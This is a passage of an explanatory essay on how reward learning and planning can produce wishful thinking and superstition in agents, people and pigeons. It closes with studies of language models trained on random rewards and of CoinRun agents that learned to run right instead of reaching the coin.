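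To fix this, the planner holds the world's probabilities constant and lets the assumption of success change only the agent's policy. It then scores each option by the ordinary average of its possible outcomes, which gives the gamble 0.1 and the sure option 5. This version of the method still deliberately varies its actions, but it takes the gamble less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent under the naive calculation.

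Many programs use a simpler, related method that needs no world model. They train the agent to imitate the actions in successful past runs. Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that exact imitation of this kind can't lower the success rate. When the method fails, it hardly changes what the agent does. For example, if an agent has tried two options equally often, and they succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time, imitating its successes raises its success rate from 50 to only 50.005 per cent.

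Successful runs contain good luck as well as good actions, and Russo points out that an agent can copy only the actions. Imitating successful runs is therefore a safe way to choose actions, but an agent that also based its forecasts on them would expect the same luck again.

The guarantee also applies only to success as the programmer defines it. If success means scoring 10 points, only the gamble can succeed, so an agent that imitates its successes will always gamble. If success means scoring at least 5 points, an agent that has tried both options equally often will take the sure one 99 per cent of the time. Russo warns that a success threshold can speed up improvement but may conflict with the true objective.

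The naive method is the clearest support so far for the common claim, because it makes a planner wishful even when its model is perfect and nobody has given it false information. But the fault comes from one way of planning, and planners that use ordinary averages don't have it.

### Believing as a kind of action

Wishful thinking in people may have a different origin. One hypothesis is that reward shapes beliefs much as it shapes actions. Two essays develop this idea, though neither reports an experiment.

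*Backchaining causes wishful thinking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts with how animals plan by backchaining, or working backwards from a goal. To eat termites, an ape needs a stick covered in them, so it must push a stick into the mound. At each stage it looks for something that makes the next stage possible, without listing everything that could prevent it. This is good enough for actions, because they usually work and it is soon obvious when they fail.

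The post proposes that people build chains of reasoning with the same machinery. They start from a conclusion that would feel good, look for a belief that would support it, then look for another to support that one. They can do all this without looking for evidence against any of these beliefs. If a chain has five steps, each with an independent 60 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about 8 per cent. Someone following a plan that unreliable would soon notice it failing, but a false belief may never cause a visible failure.

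This hypothesis explains one-sided reasoning better than it explains wishful thinking. People also build long chains of reasoning towards conclusions they dread, such as when someone with a headache becomes convinced they have a tumour. The hypothesis explains wishful thinking only if people usually start from pleasant conclusions. The post assumes that they do, because earlier minds searched for actions that would make them feel good.

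If reward shaped all beliefs, people would be far more deluded than they are. *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of seeing a lion, which is unpleasant. If reward trained the visual system, people would learn not to see lions, and the lions would eat them. The essay therefore supposes that reward trains the parts of the brain that choose actions, but not the parts that recognise things.

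Some activities fall between the two because they are actions whose purpose is to find something out. Examples are turning one's head to see whether a yellowish blob is a lion, and opening a budgeting program to see whether one is behind on one's taxes. The essay suggests that reward may have a small influence, say 5 per cent, on how the brain handles them. That would be too little to convince people that they had paid their taxes, but it could be enough to teach them not to check.

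### How looking away distorts an honest model

A person who has learned not to check whether something is true can end up with a false belief about it, even if reward never directly affects how they form beliefs. Their model may learn correctly from everything they observe, but their actions determine what they observe.

Suppose a shop takes 200 pounds on a good day and 100 on a bad one, and half the days are good. The owner dislikes bad news, so she opens the books after every good day but after only a quarter of the bad ones. The figures she sees average 180 pounds, while the true average is 150. Every figure is accurate, and she has averaged them correctly. To correct the estimate, she would have to allow for the days she didn't look, which would mean admitting why she didn't.

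Something similar may happen when people think about a plan without looking anything up, though this too is a hypothesis. Imagining how the plan could succeed is more pleasant than imagining how it could fail. If reward influences which thoughts continue, the planner will spend longer imagining success and find more ways for the plan to succeed.

If these hypotheses are right, reward learning can distort what a planner examines as well as what it believes. But looking away does not prove reward learning, because planning can also cause it. The shop owner may have learned to avoid the books because they upset her before, which would be model-free learning, or she may have expected them to upset her today and decided to spare herself, which would be planning.

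### Learning more from good news than from bad

An agent that looks at all the evidence can still become too hopeful if good news changes its estimates more than bad news does. Suppose a driver is learning how often a car park has a free space, and the true chance is 0.5. The driver uses the same rule as the model-free commuter, counting a success (finding a space) as 1 and a failure as 0, but the learning rate is 0.3 after a success and 0.1 after a failure.

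If the estimate starts at the correct value of 0.5, a success raises it by 0.15 and a failure lowers it by only 0.05. Since successes and failures are equally common, the estimate drifts upwards. At 0.75, a success adds 0.075 (0.3 × 0.25) and a failure subtracts the same amount (0.1 × 0.75), so the drift stops. The estimate still moves after each visit, but its average settles at 0.75.

In general, this kind of learning multiplies the true odds by the ratio of the two learning rates, which here is three. A true chance of 10 per cent becomes an estimate of 25 per cent, 50 per cent becomes 75, and 90 per cent becomes about 96. More experience doesn't correct the estimate, because it has already settled at the wrong value.

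The driver would still rank two such car parks correctly on average, since the one with the better true chance also gets the higher estimate. The error does harm when the driver compares an uncertain option with a certain one. If a free space is worth 1 point and a paid garage that always has room is worth 0.6, the driver will choose the car park and get, on average, 0.1 points less per visit than the garage would give.

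A model-free learner can therefore be overoptimistic without planning, contrary to the common claim. A planner can make the same error if it estimates the probabilities in its model using one learning rate for good events and another for bad ones. It has to classify each event as good or bad before learning from it, so its wishes affect a part of the model that should contain only predictions.

### The dispute over good and bad news

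Psychologists have used the belief-update task to test people for this bias. The task became well known through a 2011 study by Tali Sharot and two colleagues, and Garrett and Sharot (2023) describe it in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*. Participants estimate how likely an event, such as card fraud, is to happen to them. They see how often it happens to people like them, and later estimate their own chance again. A figure of 30 per cent is good news for someone who guessed 40 and bad news for someone who guessed 20. In many studies, people revised their estimates more after good news than after bad news.

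Critics, including Punit Shah and colleagues in 2016, argued that ordinary statistical reasoning could produce the same pattern. People may have good reasons to think their own risk differs from the average, and they should account for those reasons when they learn the average. One Bayesian version of this calculation keeps the ratio of a person's own odds to the average odds fixed.

Suppose a careful shopper believes that the average risk of card fraud is 30 per cent and that her own is 20 per cent. The table shows how she should revise her estimate of her own risk when she learns the true average.

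| True average | Distance from her first estimate | Correct new estimate | Size of revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 15 points (bad news) | 24% | 4 points |
| 5% | 15 points (good news) | 3% | 17 points |

She would seem to learn four times as much from good news, although she has no bias. The simple scoring method also misclassifies a true average of 25 per cent. It counts this as bad news because it is higher than her own estimate, but it is lower than the average she expected, so she should reduce her estimate to 16 per cent.

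Researchers who defend the existence of the bias have answered some of these points. Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, had already found that prior beliefs could explain the asymmetry in people's beliefs about risks to the population, but they reported that the asymmetry in beliefs about people's own risk remained under different definitions of good news. *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, a reply to Shah and colleagues, argues that the critics' experiments gave inconsistent results and contained statistical and methodological errors, and that the asymmetry remains when the errors are corrected.

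In 2022 Burton and colleagues, some of whom had also written the earlier critique, reported the same asymmetry for events that people neither want nor fear. If it occurs for such events, wishes can't be the cause. In 2023 Garrett and Sharot tried to repeat this finding with 100 people and 39 events, such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks. They analysed only the events that each person rated as neutral, about 19 on average, and found no difference between upward and downward revisions. They still found none when they left out the quarter of neutral cases that the simple scoring method might have misclassified.

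This weakens the argument that the task always produces a false bias, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The 2023 study had no preregistered plan, and because it analysed only neutral events, it can't show that the same people were biased about unpleasant ones. Its reanalysis of the critics' data also gave more mixed results than its conclusion suggests. Of four measures applied to the pooled data from 500 people, one showed a clear asymmetry for neutral events, and the other three fell just short of statistical significance.

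An older way of measuring optimism has a similar weakness. Researchers ask people whether a misfortune is more or less likely to happen to them than to the average person. Suppose a disease will strike 5 people in 100, and a perfect test has told each person whether they will get it. The other 95 will truthfully answer that their risk is below average, so the group looks optimistic even though nobody in it is wrong. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn had already analysed this problem with rare events when *Unrealistic comparative optimism* described it and reported several experiments designed to avoid it. In four of them, people did not rate misfortunes as less likely for themselves than for someone else.

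### Claiming skill and blaming luck

People may also protect a flattering belief in how they explain their results. In *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues (2025) tested this with a version of whack-a-mole. In some periods, players received positive feedback if they hit close enough to the centre of the mole, while in others the feedback was random. The game switched between the two without warning, after about 28 trials on average. After each hit, players said whether they thought the feedback reflected skill or chance.

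The 66 players were right 65 per cent of the time. The group excluded 15 of them, mainly for performing no better than chance or always giving the same confidence rating. The other 51 answered "skill" much more often after positive feedback than after negative feedback. A small difference would have been reasonable, because positive feedback was slightly more common in the skill periods (56 per cent of trials, against 50 per cent). A player who considered only the latest result, and thought both kinds of period equally common, should have put the chance of a skill period at 53 per cent after a success and 47 per cent after a failure.

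Okamoto and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to the answers to see where the bias came from. Players gave more weight to positive feedback, as they would if they learned more from good news. But they also behaved as if the part of the mole that counted as a good hit extended almost twice as far from the centre as it did. This inflated sense of skill explained more of their behaviour. Removing it from the model worsened the fit by about 62 points on a standard measure, compared with about 19 for weighting both kinds of feedback equally and about 38 for removing a separate tendency to answer "skill" after positive feedback.

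A player who overestimates her skill can reason well and still blame luck. If she believes she hit the target and the game reports a miss, random feedback is the natural explanation. This reasoning keeps her from correcting her mistaken belief about her aim, because every failure looks like evidence about the game instead of about her. The experiment doesn't show how she came to overrate her aim, so it can't establish that a wish was the original cause.

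### When repetition looks like optimism

Other researchers have looked for biased learning in experiments where people repeatedly choose between options with uncertain rewards. They can't observe the learning rates, so they estimate them from the choices. Okamoto and colleagues note that some of these studies have found faster learning from good results than from bad ones, while others have found the opposite.

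A tendency to repeat choices can look like the first of these patterns. Suppose a player values option A at 0.55 and option B at 0.5. She picks A and gets nothing. With a learning rate of 0.2, A's value should fall to 0.44, and she should switch to B. If she picks A again, a researcher could conclude that she learns slowly from bad news, since a learning rate of 0.05 would leave A at 0.52, still ahead of B. But she may have lowered A's value to 0.44 and picked it again only because she had just chosen it.

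Researchers can try to separate the two explanations by fitting a model that includes both, but this doesn't always work. In simulations of learners that treated good and bad news alike but tended to repeat their choices, fitting such a model still produced a false bias. With one common fitting method, the false bias disappeared only after about 100,000 trials, far more than any person could complete. The opposite mistake was less common, since learners with a real bias rarely appeared to have an extra tendency to repeat their choices.

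This objection doesn't apply to the belief-update task, in which people revise numerical estimates instead of choosing repeatedly between options. But it does mean that a high learning rate for good news is weak evidence of wishful thinking when the rate is estimated from choices alone.

### Hoping not to get a shock

The strongest evidence that wishes change human judgments comes from experiments that vary what people want to be true. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five such experiments, with 1,714 participants in all. In the first, 60 people in a laboratory in Amsterdam saw a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and said whether it tilted left or right. When the pattern tilted in one of the two directions, the participant had a one-in-three chance of receiving an electric shock within the next eight seconds.

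The experimenters varied which direction signaled a possible shock, so a general preference for answering "left" or "right" couldn't explain the results. The participants' answers had no effect on the shocks, and accurate answers could earn them money, so they had good reason to report what they saw. Even so, they were less accurate when the screen showed the pattern that could bring a shock.

Three further experiments, with 1,054 people online, replaced the shock with a loss of money. In one, participants had to combine information from eight patterns, and in another they had to judge whether an array of 100 dots contained more blue or more red. Wishful thinking appeared in all three experiments and was greater when the evidence was more ambiguous.

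Engelmann and colleagues had predicted these effects with a model in which people trade accuracy for comfort. In simplified form, the model gives the amount by which a person's belief in the threat falls:

shift in belief = F / (M + 2λ)

Here F is the relief the person would get from being sure there was no threat, M is the bonus for accuracy and λ is the mental cost of distorting a belief. In the model, λ is higher when the evidence is clearer. If F is 1, M is 2 and λ is 4, the shift is 0.1, so a person who was 70 per cent sure of having seen the threatening pattern would end up 60 per cent sure. Raising M to 12 would halve the shift.

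As the model predicted, people engaged in less wishful thinking when the evidence was less ambiguous, but incentives mostly did not have the predicted effect. In the first three experiments, larger bonuses made people slower and, by their own report, more attentive, but did not reduce wishful thinking, even when the larger bonus was 200 times the smaller one. Larger bonuses reduced it only in the dot task, where participants had up to 40 seconds to look or count, and only among those who used that time to become more accurate. Larger losses made people more anxious but not significantly more wishful. People therefore don't seem to adjust their self-deception finely to its costs and benefits.

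The fifth experiment compared losses with gains among 600 people. Wishful thinking appeared again for losses, but people were slightly pessimistic about gains. This is a problem for any theory in which reward strengthens pleasant beliefs in general, because such a theory predicts optimism about gains too. The researchers suggest that anxiety and other negative emotions are an important cause, which may explain why earlier experiments, nearly all of them about gains, gave mixed results.

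These experiments show that a threat can change what people report seeing, but not whether reward learning is responsible. A participant who is right 70 per cent of the time would get a shock after 10 per cent of her answers that the pattern is harmless and 23 per cent of her answers that it is threatening. A model-free learner that learned from the shocks following each answer would come to favour "harmless", even though the answers don't affect the shocks. The researchers present evidence that participants did not believe their answers controlled the shocks, but model-free learning doesn't require any belief about what causes them.

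### Belief as an unconscious decision

Holding a belief can help or harm a person, regardless of whether it would be pleasant if it were true. *Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026) bases a theory of motivated reasoning on this distinction. In this model, the mind forms beliefs in two unconscious stages. It first estimates the probability of each hypothesis from the evidence. It then works out the expected value of accepting each one, and the hypothesis with the highest expected value becomes the conscious belief.

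In one of Rigoli's examples, a person unconsciously judges from the evidence that dramatic climate change has a probability of 20 per cent. Accepting the hypothesis is worth 10 if it is true and 2 if it is false, so its expected value is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. If accepting the opposite hypothesis has an expected value of 2, the person will sincerely believe in dramatic climate change despite its low probability. Their confidence depends on the difference between the two expected values, here 1.6.

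In the model, wishes affect a belief only through what the person gains or loses by holding it, so the model does not predict that people are generally optimistic. Suppose a hypothesis would bring someone 100 points if it were true, whether or not they believed it. Those points add equally to the value of believing it and of not believing it, so they have no effect on the choice. Rigoli argues that this fits the evidence, which is mixed on general optimism but more consistent on the effects of unequal losses.

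His main example is a 2009 study by Harris and colleagues. Participants read about a child who picks and eats apples in an orchard where some of the fruit is deadly. They judged the child more likely to pick a poisonous apple when the father could still build a fence in response to their estimate than when he could do nothing. An underestimate could do harm only when the father could act on the estimate.

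Rigoli's model can reconcile this with the shock experiments, where people underestimated a threat, if relief from anxiety counts as a benefit of believing. Those participants couldn't prevent the shock, so underestimating it could only lose them a bonus, and it may have spared them some anxiety. But the model can fit almost any belief unless someone independently measures the belief's benefits and harms. It does make one firm prediction, that a stronger motive to be accurate should reduce bias, but larger bonuses had no such effect in three of the four experiments that tested them.

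A planner doesn't need to choose its beliefs this way, because it can consider how bad each outcome would be when it chooses its actions. Someone who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of rain can carry an umbrella without believing that it will rain. If her dislike of getting wet makes her believe it will rain, she may also cancel a picnic that was worth the risk.

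## Why do reward-driven learners become superstitious?

A learner that strengthens rewarded actions can become superstitious without holding any belief about what its actions achieve. If a reward happens to follow an action, the learner repeats that action more often, which makes the next reward more likely to follow it too. Psychologists have used this loop to explain superstition. Some learning rules do produce it, but the most famous evidence for it, from pigeons, is weaker than its reputation suggests.

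### Pigeons fed by a clock

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the psychologist B. F. Skinner described an experiment in which a clock gave hungry pigeons food every 15 seconds, regardless of their behaviour. Six of the eight birds developed routines so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned anticlockwise around the cage two or three times between meals. Another thrust its head into an upper corner, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two birds swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and one made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it.

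Skinner explained the routines by accidental reward. If a bird happens to be turning when food arrives, it turns more often, which makes it more likely to be turning when the next meal comes. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) call this a positive feedback loop. Skinner expected the loop to work best when the interval between meals was short. Soon after eating, a pigeon is still near the feeder and behaves much the same way each time, so a quick second meal will probably follow the same movement as the first. A long wait also leaves time for many unrewarded repetitions, which weaken the response.

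An established routine, however, could survive longer intervals between feedings. One bird that received food once a minute developed a hop from its right foot to its left. After Skinner stopped the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it almost stopped. The hop returned when the feeding resumed. Skinner then stopped the food again until the hop disappeared. When he resumed feeding this time, the bird developed a different routine of walking around the cage.

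Skinner compared the pigeons to card players with rituals for changing their luck, and to a bowler who twists an arm after releasing the ball. He conceded that the bowler's case is different, because the twist resembles movements that steer the ball before its release. The card player's ritual has no such origin, and he thought the variety of the pigeons' routines showed that those routines had none either.

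### A closer look at the pigeons

Most of this evidence was informal observation. The only measurements in the 1948 paper came from a device that counted one bird's steps (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022, *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*). *The "Superstition" Experiment* (Staddon and Simmelhag, 1971) repeated the procedure with four pigeons and recorded 16 kinds of behaviour throughout the interval between meals. Food came every 12 seconds in one phase and at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds in another.

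The birds' behaviour settled into two kinds. Just after eating, they turned, flapped their wings, pecked the floor or moved along the wall, and these activities varied from bird to bird. As the next meal approached, the birds behaved much more alike. All but one ended up pecking at the wall that held the feeder until the food came, and the exception did the same after its feeding schedule changed.

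The way pecking developed is a greater problem for the accidental-reward account. In the early sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the feeder opening. They were also doing this most often when food arrived, so accidental reward should have strengthened it. Instead, they abruptly stopped and began to peck. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, though it had not pecked in any earlier session. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, says this result directly contradicts Skinner's explanation.

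Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that the pigeons began pecking because pigeons peck at food, and the passage of time had become a signal that food was coming. A light can have the same effect. In an earlier experiment they describe, pigeons kept pecking a key that regularly lit up before food, even though each peck turned off the light and cancelled the meal. A learner that repeated only rewarded actions would have stopped pecking.

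Other experiments support this. Timberlake and Lucas found that nearly all their birds turned away from the feeder after eating and came back partway through the interval. The birds mostly stepped, bobbed their heads and pressed their breasts against the wall instead of pecking it. They did much the same even when they lost the meal for being near the feeder in the last three seconds. Ingvarsson and Fernandez also describe work in which doves behaved much like pigeons, while chickens scratched and pecked at the floor, as their wild relatives do when looking for food.

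Their review includes a more direct test of accidental reward. Several groups trained pigeons to peck a key for food, then switched them to food that came on a timer. Since the birds were already pecking often, many meals should have followed a peck by chance and kept the habit going. But pecking declined in many of these studies, often almost to nothing.

Skinner held to his view, writing later in *Upon Further Reflection* that he had repeated the demonstration many times and that each pigeon's ritual was unpredictable. He may have been watching a different part of the interval between meals. Staddon and Simmelhag note that the activities just after a meal are often more striking than the pecking before the next one, and those activities did differ between birds. But they rarely coincided with food, so accidental reward can't easily explain them. The experiments show that food on a timer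 brings out much behaviour that a pigeon was already disposed to produce. They involved few birds, though, and do not rule out that accidental reward sometimes works in pigeons.

### How many people become superstitious?

In *Superstitious behavior in humans*, Ono (1987) put each of 20 students in a room with three large levers and did not tell them to do anything in particular. A counter added a point every 30 or 60 seconds, either exactly or on average, whatever the student did. Three of the students developed persistent superstitious behaviour.

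Young children seem more susceptible. Wagner and Morris tested 12 preschool children with a mechanical clown that dispensed marbles every 15 or 30 seconds, which the children could trade for toys (*Acquisition of Superstitious Behavior with Children*, 1980 conference paper; study published in 1987). Between a third and a half of the children appeared to acquire superstitions, such as touching the clown or making faces. Four others had favourite behaviours that the researchers hesitated to call superstitious, and three showed very little repeated behaviour.

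It is hard to tell what kind of learning produced these results. A student who pulls a lever and sees a point appear may think "pulling the lever earns points" and act on that theory. The superstition would then come from a bad model rather than from model-free learning. Ingvarsson and Fernandez think that people making up such rules is at least as plausible an explanation as the reward directly strengthening the action. Other people can also affect whether a superstition lasts. In Benvenuti, de Toledo and colleagues' *Behavior and illusions* (2018), superstitious behaviour faded in people tested alone but lasted under social exposure.

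Therapists also give rewards on a timer to reduce unwanted behaviour. If accidental reward easily created superstitions, this treatment should often produce strange new habits or keep the unwanted behaviour going. Ingvarsson and Fernandez report that such effects seem rare and short-lived.

### How equal rewards create a favourite

The mechanism that Skinner proposed is nevertheless real in some learning rules. Suppose an agent has two actions, A and B, and each earns 1 point every time. Let p be the probability that the agent chooses A. The agent strengthens whatever it has just done in proportion to the reward:

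after choosing A, p rises by a(1 − p)

after choosing B, p falls by ap

Here a is the learning rate. Choosing B lowers p because it raises the probability of B, which is 1 − p, by the same rule. The expected change in p is the chance of each choice multiplied by its effect:

p × a(1 − p) − (1 − p) × ap = 0

On average, then, the rule favours neither action. For example, when p is 80 per cent and a is 0.1, the agent chooses A four times in five, and each such choice raises p by 2 percentage points. It chooses B one time in five, and each such choice lowers p by 8 points, so the two effects cancel out.

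But each choice moves p up or down. The variance of a single change is a²p(1 − p), which shrinks towards zero only as p approaches 0 or 1. So p wanders until it is close to one of those values, where the agent almost always makes the same choice and keeps strengthening it. Since the average of p never changes, the chance of ending with A equals the starting value of p. Out of 1,000 agents that start at 50 per cent, about 500 will end up choosing A almost every time and about 500 will end up choosing B, even though all of them received the same reward on every trial.

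A high learning rate makes this happen quickly. When the rate is 0.5, about 58 per cent of agents repeat their first choice forever.

This does no harm while both actions earn the same, apart from any effort the favourite involves, but it does harm when one action is better. Suppose B earns only 0.8 points while A still earns 1, and the update is proportional to the points. The expected change now favours A, but with a at 0.5, about 22 per cent of agents choose B on the first trial and never try anything else.

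The simplest policy-gradient methods resemble this rule. If both actions always earn 1 point, the updates favour neither action on average, but chance still moves the agent towards one of them. The updates shrink as the agent becomes nearly certain to choose one action, so it tends to strongly prefer an arbitrary action for a long time without settling on it permanently.

### What prediction errors correct

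The drift stops if the agent learns from the reward prediction error instead of the raw reward. The agent keeps a running estimate, b, of the reward it usually gets, and replaces the reward r in the rule with the error r − b. After choosing A, p changes by a(r − b)(1 − p). When every action earns 1 point, b soon approaches 1, so the errors approach zero and p stops changing.

The table compares three groups of agents that all start at p = 50 per cent with a at 0.1. It gives the standard deviation of p in percentage points, which measures how far the agents have typically moved from 50. A value of 50 means every agent has settled on one action or the other. In the middle column, b starts at zero and moves a fifth of the way towards each reward. In the last column, either action earns 1 point half the time at random, and b is already correct at 0.5.

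| Trials | Raw reward, always paid | Prediction error, always paid | Prediction error, paid half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 8 | 8 |
| 100 | 40 | 8 | 23 |
| 500 | 50 | 8 | about 40 |

With steady rewards, the agents drift a little until they learn what to expect. With random rewards, they keep drifting. Each reward is half a point better than expected and each miss half a point worse, so every lucky trial still strengthens the action that came before it. Subtracting the expected reward slows the drift but can't remove it, because the agent can't tell from a single trial whether its action caused the reward.

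A lower learning rate helps prevent superstition. Halving the rate halves the pull towards an action that is truly better, but cuts the variance of each random step to a quarter. Learning is also slower, as with the commuter and the closed bridge.

Prediction errors also do not help an agent that never compares its options. Suppose the commuter has two equally good bridges, both with stored values of zero. After one trip, the value of the first bridge it tries rises to 2. If the commuter always takes the route with the highest stored value, it will use that bridge every day and never try the other. Its estimate of that bridge's value will become accurate, but it will still prefer the bridge only because it tried it first.

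### Credit for the wrong action

When a reward follows a series of actions, simple policy-gradient learning credits all of them and relies on repetition to cancel out the undeserved credit, which can take a very long time. Suppose a player wins half of all games and has tried 50 harmless rituals, each in 100 separate games. Through luck alone, the win rate with any one ritual will typically differ from 50 per cent by about 5 points, and the luckiest ritual will have a win rate of about 61 per cent. This is the optimizer's curse again, but with rituals instead of plans and without a world model. To make the false credit ten times smaller, the player would need a hundred times as many games.

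More experience doesn't help if two actions always occur together. In *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans*, Catania and Cutts (1963) gave people two buttons. Pressing one earned a reward at irregular intervals averaging 30 seconds, while pressing the other never earned anything. Many people kept pressing the useless button because they often pressed it shortly before a press on the useful one earned a reward.

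Suppose a learner gives the latest action full credit for a reward and each earlier action 90 per cent as much as the one after it. A useless press just before a rewarded press then gets 90 per cent as much credit as the rewarded one. The learner can discover the mistake only if it sometimes presses the useful button alone, and the more firmly it has learned the sequence, the less often it will try this. Catania and Cutts added a delay between a press on the useless button and any reward for the useful one, which reduced or ended the useless presses.

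An agent can handle delayed rewards better by learning from changes in expected value, as the commuter did at the junction, but only if it can distinguish the situations that come between an action and its reward. If two of those situations look the same to the agent, it stores one value for both, so an action that leads to the worse one gets credit for leading to the better one.

### Avoidance after bad luck

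Chance can also teach an agent to avoid something good. Jerker Denrell and James March analysed this in 2001 and called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that once a cat has sat on a hot stove lid, it will not sit on a cold one either.

Suppose a risky option gives 3 points or −1 with equal chance, so it is worth 1 point on average, while a safe option always gives 0. An agent tries the risky option first and then always takes the option with the higher stored value. Half of such agents lose on the first try. Their stored value for the risky option falls below zero, so they switch to the safe option and never try the risky one again, which leaves their low estimate uncorrected.

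Some of the others give up later. If the agents judge the risky option by the plain average of its results, and leave when that average falls below zero, about 54 per cent eventually abandon it. The rest keep choosing it because their averages settle near 1. The commuter's rule, which gives recent results more weight, leads more agents to leave. At a learning rate of 0.2, seven losses in a row are enough to make any agent leave, however well it has done before. Such a run takes 254 tries on average to appear, so every agent eventually settles on the safe option and misses out on an average of one point per trial.

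Good luck has no such lasting effect. An agent that overestimates the risky option keeps choosing it and sees results that correct the estimate, while one that underestimates it stops choosing it and gets no such correction. Agents that learn only from what they choose therefore tend to be too pessimistic about the options they have given up, even if they treat good and bad results the same way. The bias comes from which results they see, as it did for the shop owner who avoided her books on bad days, though hers made her too hopeful.

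Occasional exploration corrects the error, as does learning what reward the risky option would have given. A planner that already knows the odds can treat one loss as bad luck, but one that estimates them from its own attempts and always follows its best estimate can make the same error.

Rituals meant to prevent misfortune can last for a similar reason, since the only way to test them is to stop. In experiments by Aeschleman and colleagues that Ingvarsson and Fernandez review, some people tried to keep the word "bad" off a screen, though nothing they did affected it. Those who saw the word only every six minutes or not at all were the most confident that they had found a way to control it. These results are self-reports, so they may reflect explicit theories more than trained habits.

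### When false alarms are worth it

An agent that never acted on a false connection would also miss many true ones. Foster and Kokko (2008), in *The evolution of superstitious and superstition-like behaviour*, ask when natural selection should favour treating one event as the cause of another. In simplified form, an animal does better by acting on a doubtful link when:

probability that the link is real × benefit of acting if it is real > cost of acting

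Suppose an animal hears a rustle that has a 2 per cent chance of coming from a predator. Escaping a predator gains 100 points, and running away always loses 1. Running therefore gains an average of 2 points for the 1 it loses, so the animal should run, even though there will be no predator 98 per cent of the time. It should stay only if the chance of a predator is below 1 per cent.

In the model, the best strategy can even include responding to a signal that never predicts the event. Suppose rustling grass means a predator 4 per cent of the time and rustling leaves overhead never do. If an animal can't tell the two sounds apart and hears them equally often, a rustle means a predator 2 per cent of the time overall, and the animal does best to run from both. To an observer who could tell the sounds apart, running from the leaves would look superstitious.

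This is a good argument for tolerating false alarms when misses do much more harm, but a weaker one for superstition itself. An animal can run at a 2 per cent risk of a predator without believing one is there, just as a person can buy fire insurance without expecting the house to burn down. The psychologist Bruce Hood raised a related objection in The Independent, that the model doesn't address the psychology of superstitious belief and defines superstition very narrowly. The inequality also doesn't justify keeping a ritual that the agent could test with little effort or risk. If the link turns out not to exist, the ritual has no benefit to offset even a small loss.

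### Language models rewarded at random

Machine-learning researchers have run something like the pigeon experiment on language models. A common way to improve a model's mathematics is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes several answers to each problem and a checking program rewards the correct ones. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues replaced the checker's rewards with ones unrelated to whether the answer was correct.

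*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that accuracy also rose when the experimenters rewarded only the format of an answer, or rewarded wrong answers. Two other families of models, Llama and OLMo2, improved little or got worse.

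Random rewards contain no information about mathematics. Training programs usually compare each answer's reward with the average for the same problem, so coin tosses should push the model in no particular direction, as with agents A and B. Researchers have proposed three explanations for why Qwen improved anyway.

One possible explanation is clipping, which limits how much a single update can change the probability of each piece of text. The limit is proportional to the current probability. If it is 20 per cent, a word with a probability of 2 per cent can rise only to 2.4 per cent, while a word at 85 per cent can rise to 100 per cent. Clipping can therefore strengthen the model's existing habits. Qwen's mathematical model tends to reason in a style like computer code, and on this account training with random rewards strengthened that habit, which happened to be useful.

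Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. When researchers gave it the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it correctly filled in the rest for 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. The gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent competition, and on a benchmark free of such contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

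The third explanation is that strong models of any family can improve under random rewards. Its supporters calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a training signal, and they report gains in models other than Qwen. Prompt wording complicates all these comparisons. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's math models are very sensitive to it, so leaving out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box can change a study's baseline score.

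*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open, because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models. A newer experiment, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), supports the view that the starting point matters. Two versions of a model received identical answers and identical random rewards, but one changed more than the other. Training a model on meaningless strings of text also gave sharply different results with and without an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. According to the paper, a prompt can bring out useful behaviour the model already has, and some of the random updates then reinforce it.

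Food on a timer mostly brought out pecking and searching, which pigeons do anyway. Similarly, random rewards may mostly bring out ways of answering that a model had already learned. In both cases, the reward doesn't explain which behaviour appears. A rise in test scores is therefore poor evidence that a reward taught a model anything, unless the experimenter also tries a random reward and a test that the model can't have seen.

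### Learning something that goes with the goal

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from correct rewards. CoinRun is a video game in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level.

Running to the right really did earn the reward during training, so this is not quite superstition; the mistake was about why it did. Every reward strengthened "go to the coin" and "go to the right" equally, just as every reward for the two buttons followed both presses. Prediction errors do not correct the mistake, because both rules predict the reward perfectly. Only experience in which the two rules call for different actions can correct it. Putting the coin elsewhere in even a small share of the training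 levels made the mistake less common.

A designer who doesn't know which lessons the agent has confused can't easily choose those levels by hand. In 2025 Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that search for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. In simple grid worlds, these methods were better at preventing the error than training on randomly generated levels, but they didn't always succeed.

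A world model does not by itself prevent the confusion. A planner that learned to predict rewards by training on the original levels could also predict them at the right-hand wall, and would then plan an efficient route past the coin. It would avoid the mistake if its programmer had specified in the model that the coin earns the point.

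## What happens to habits when goals change?

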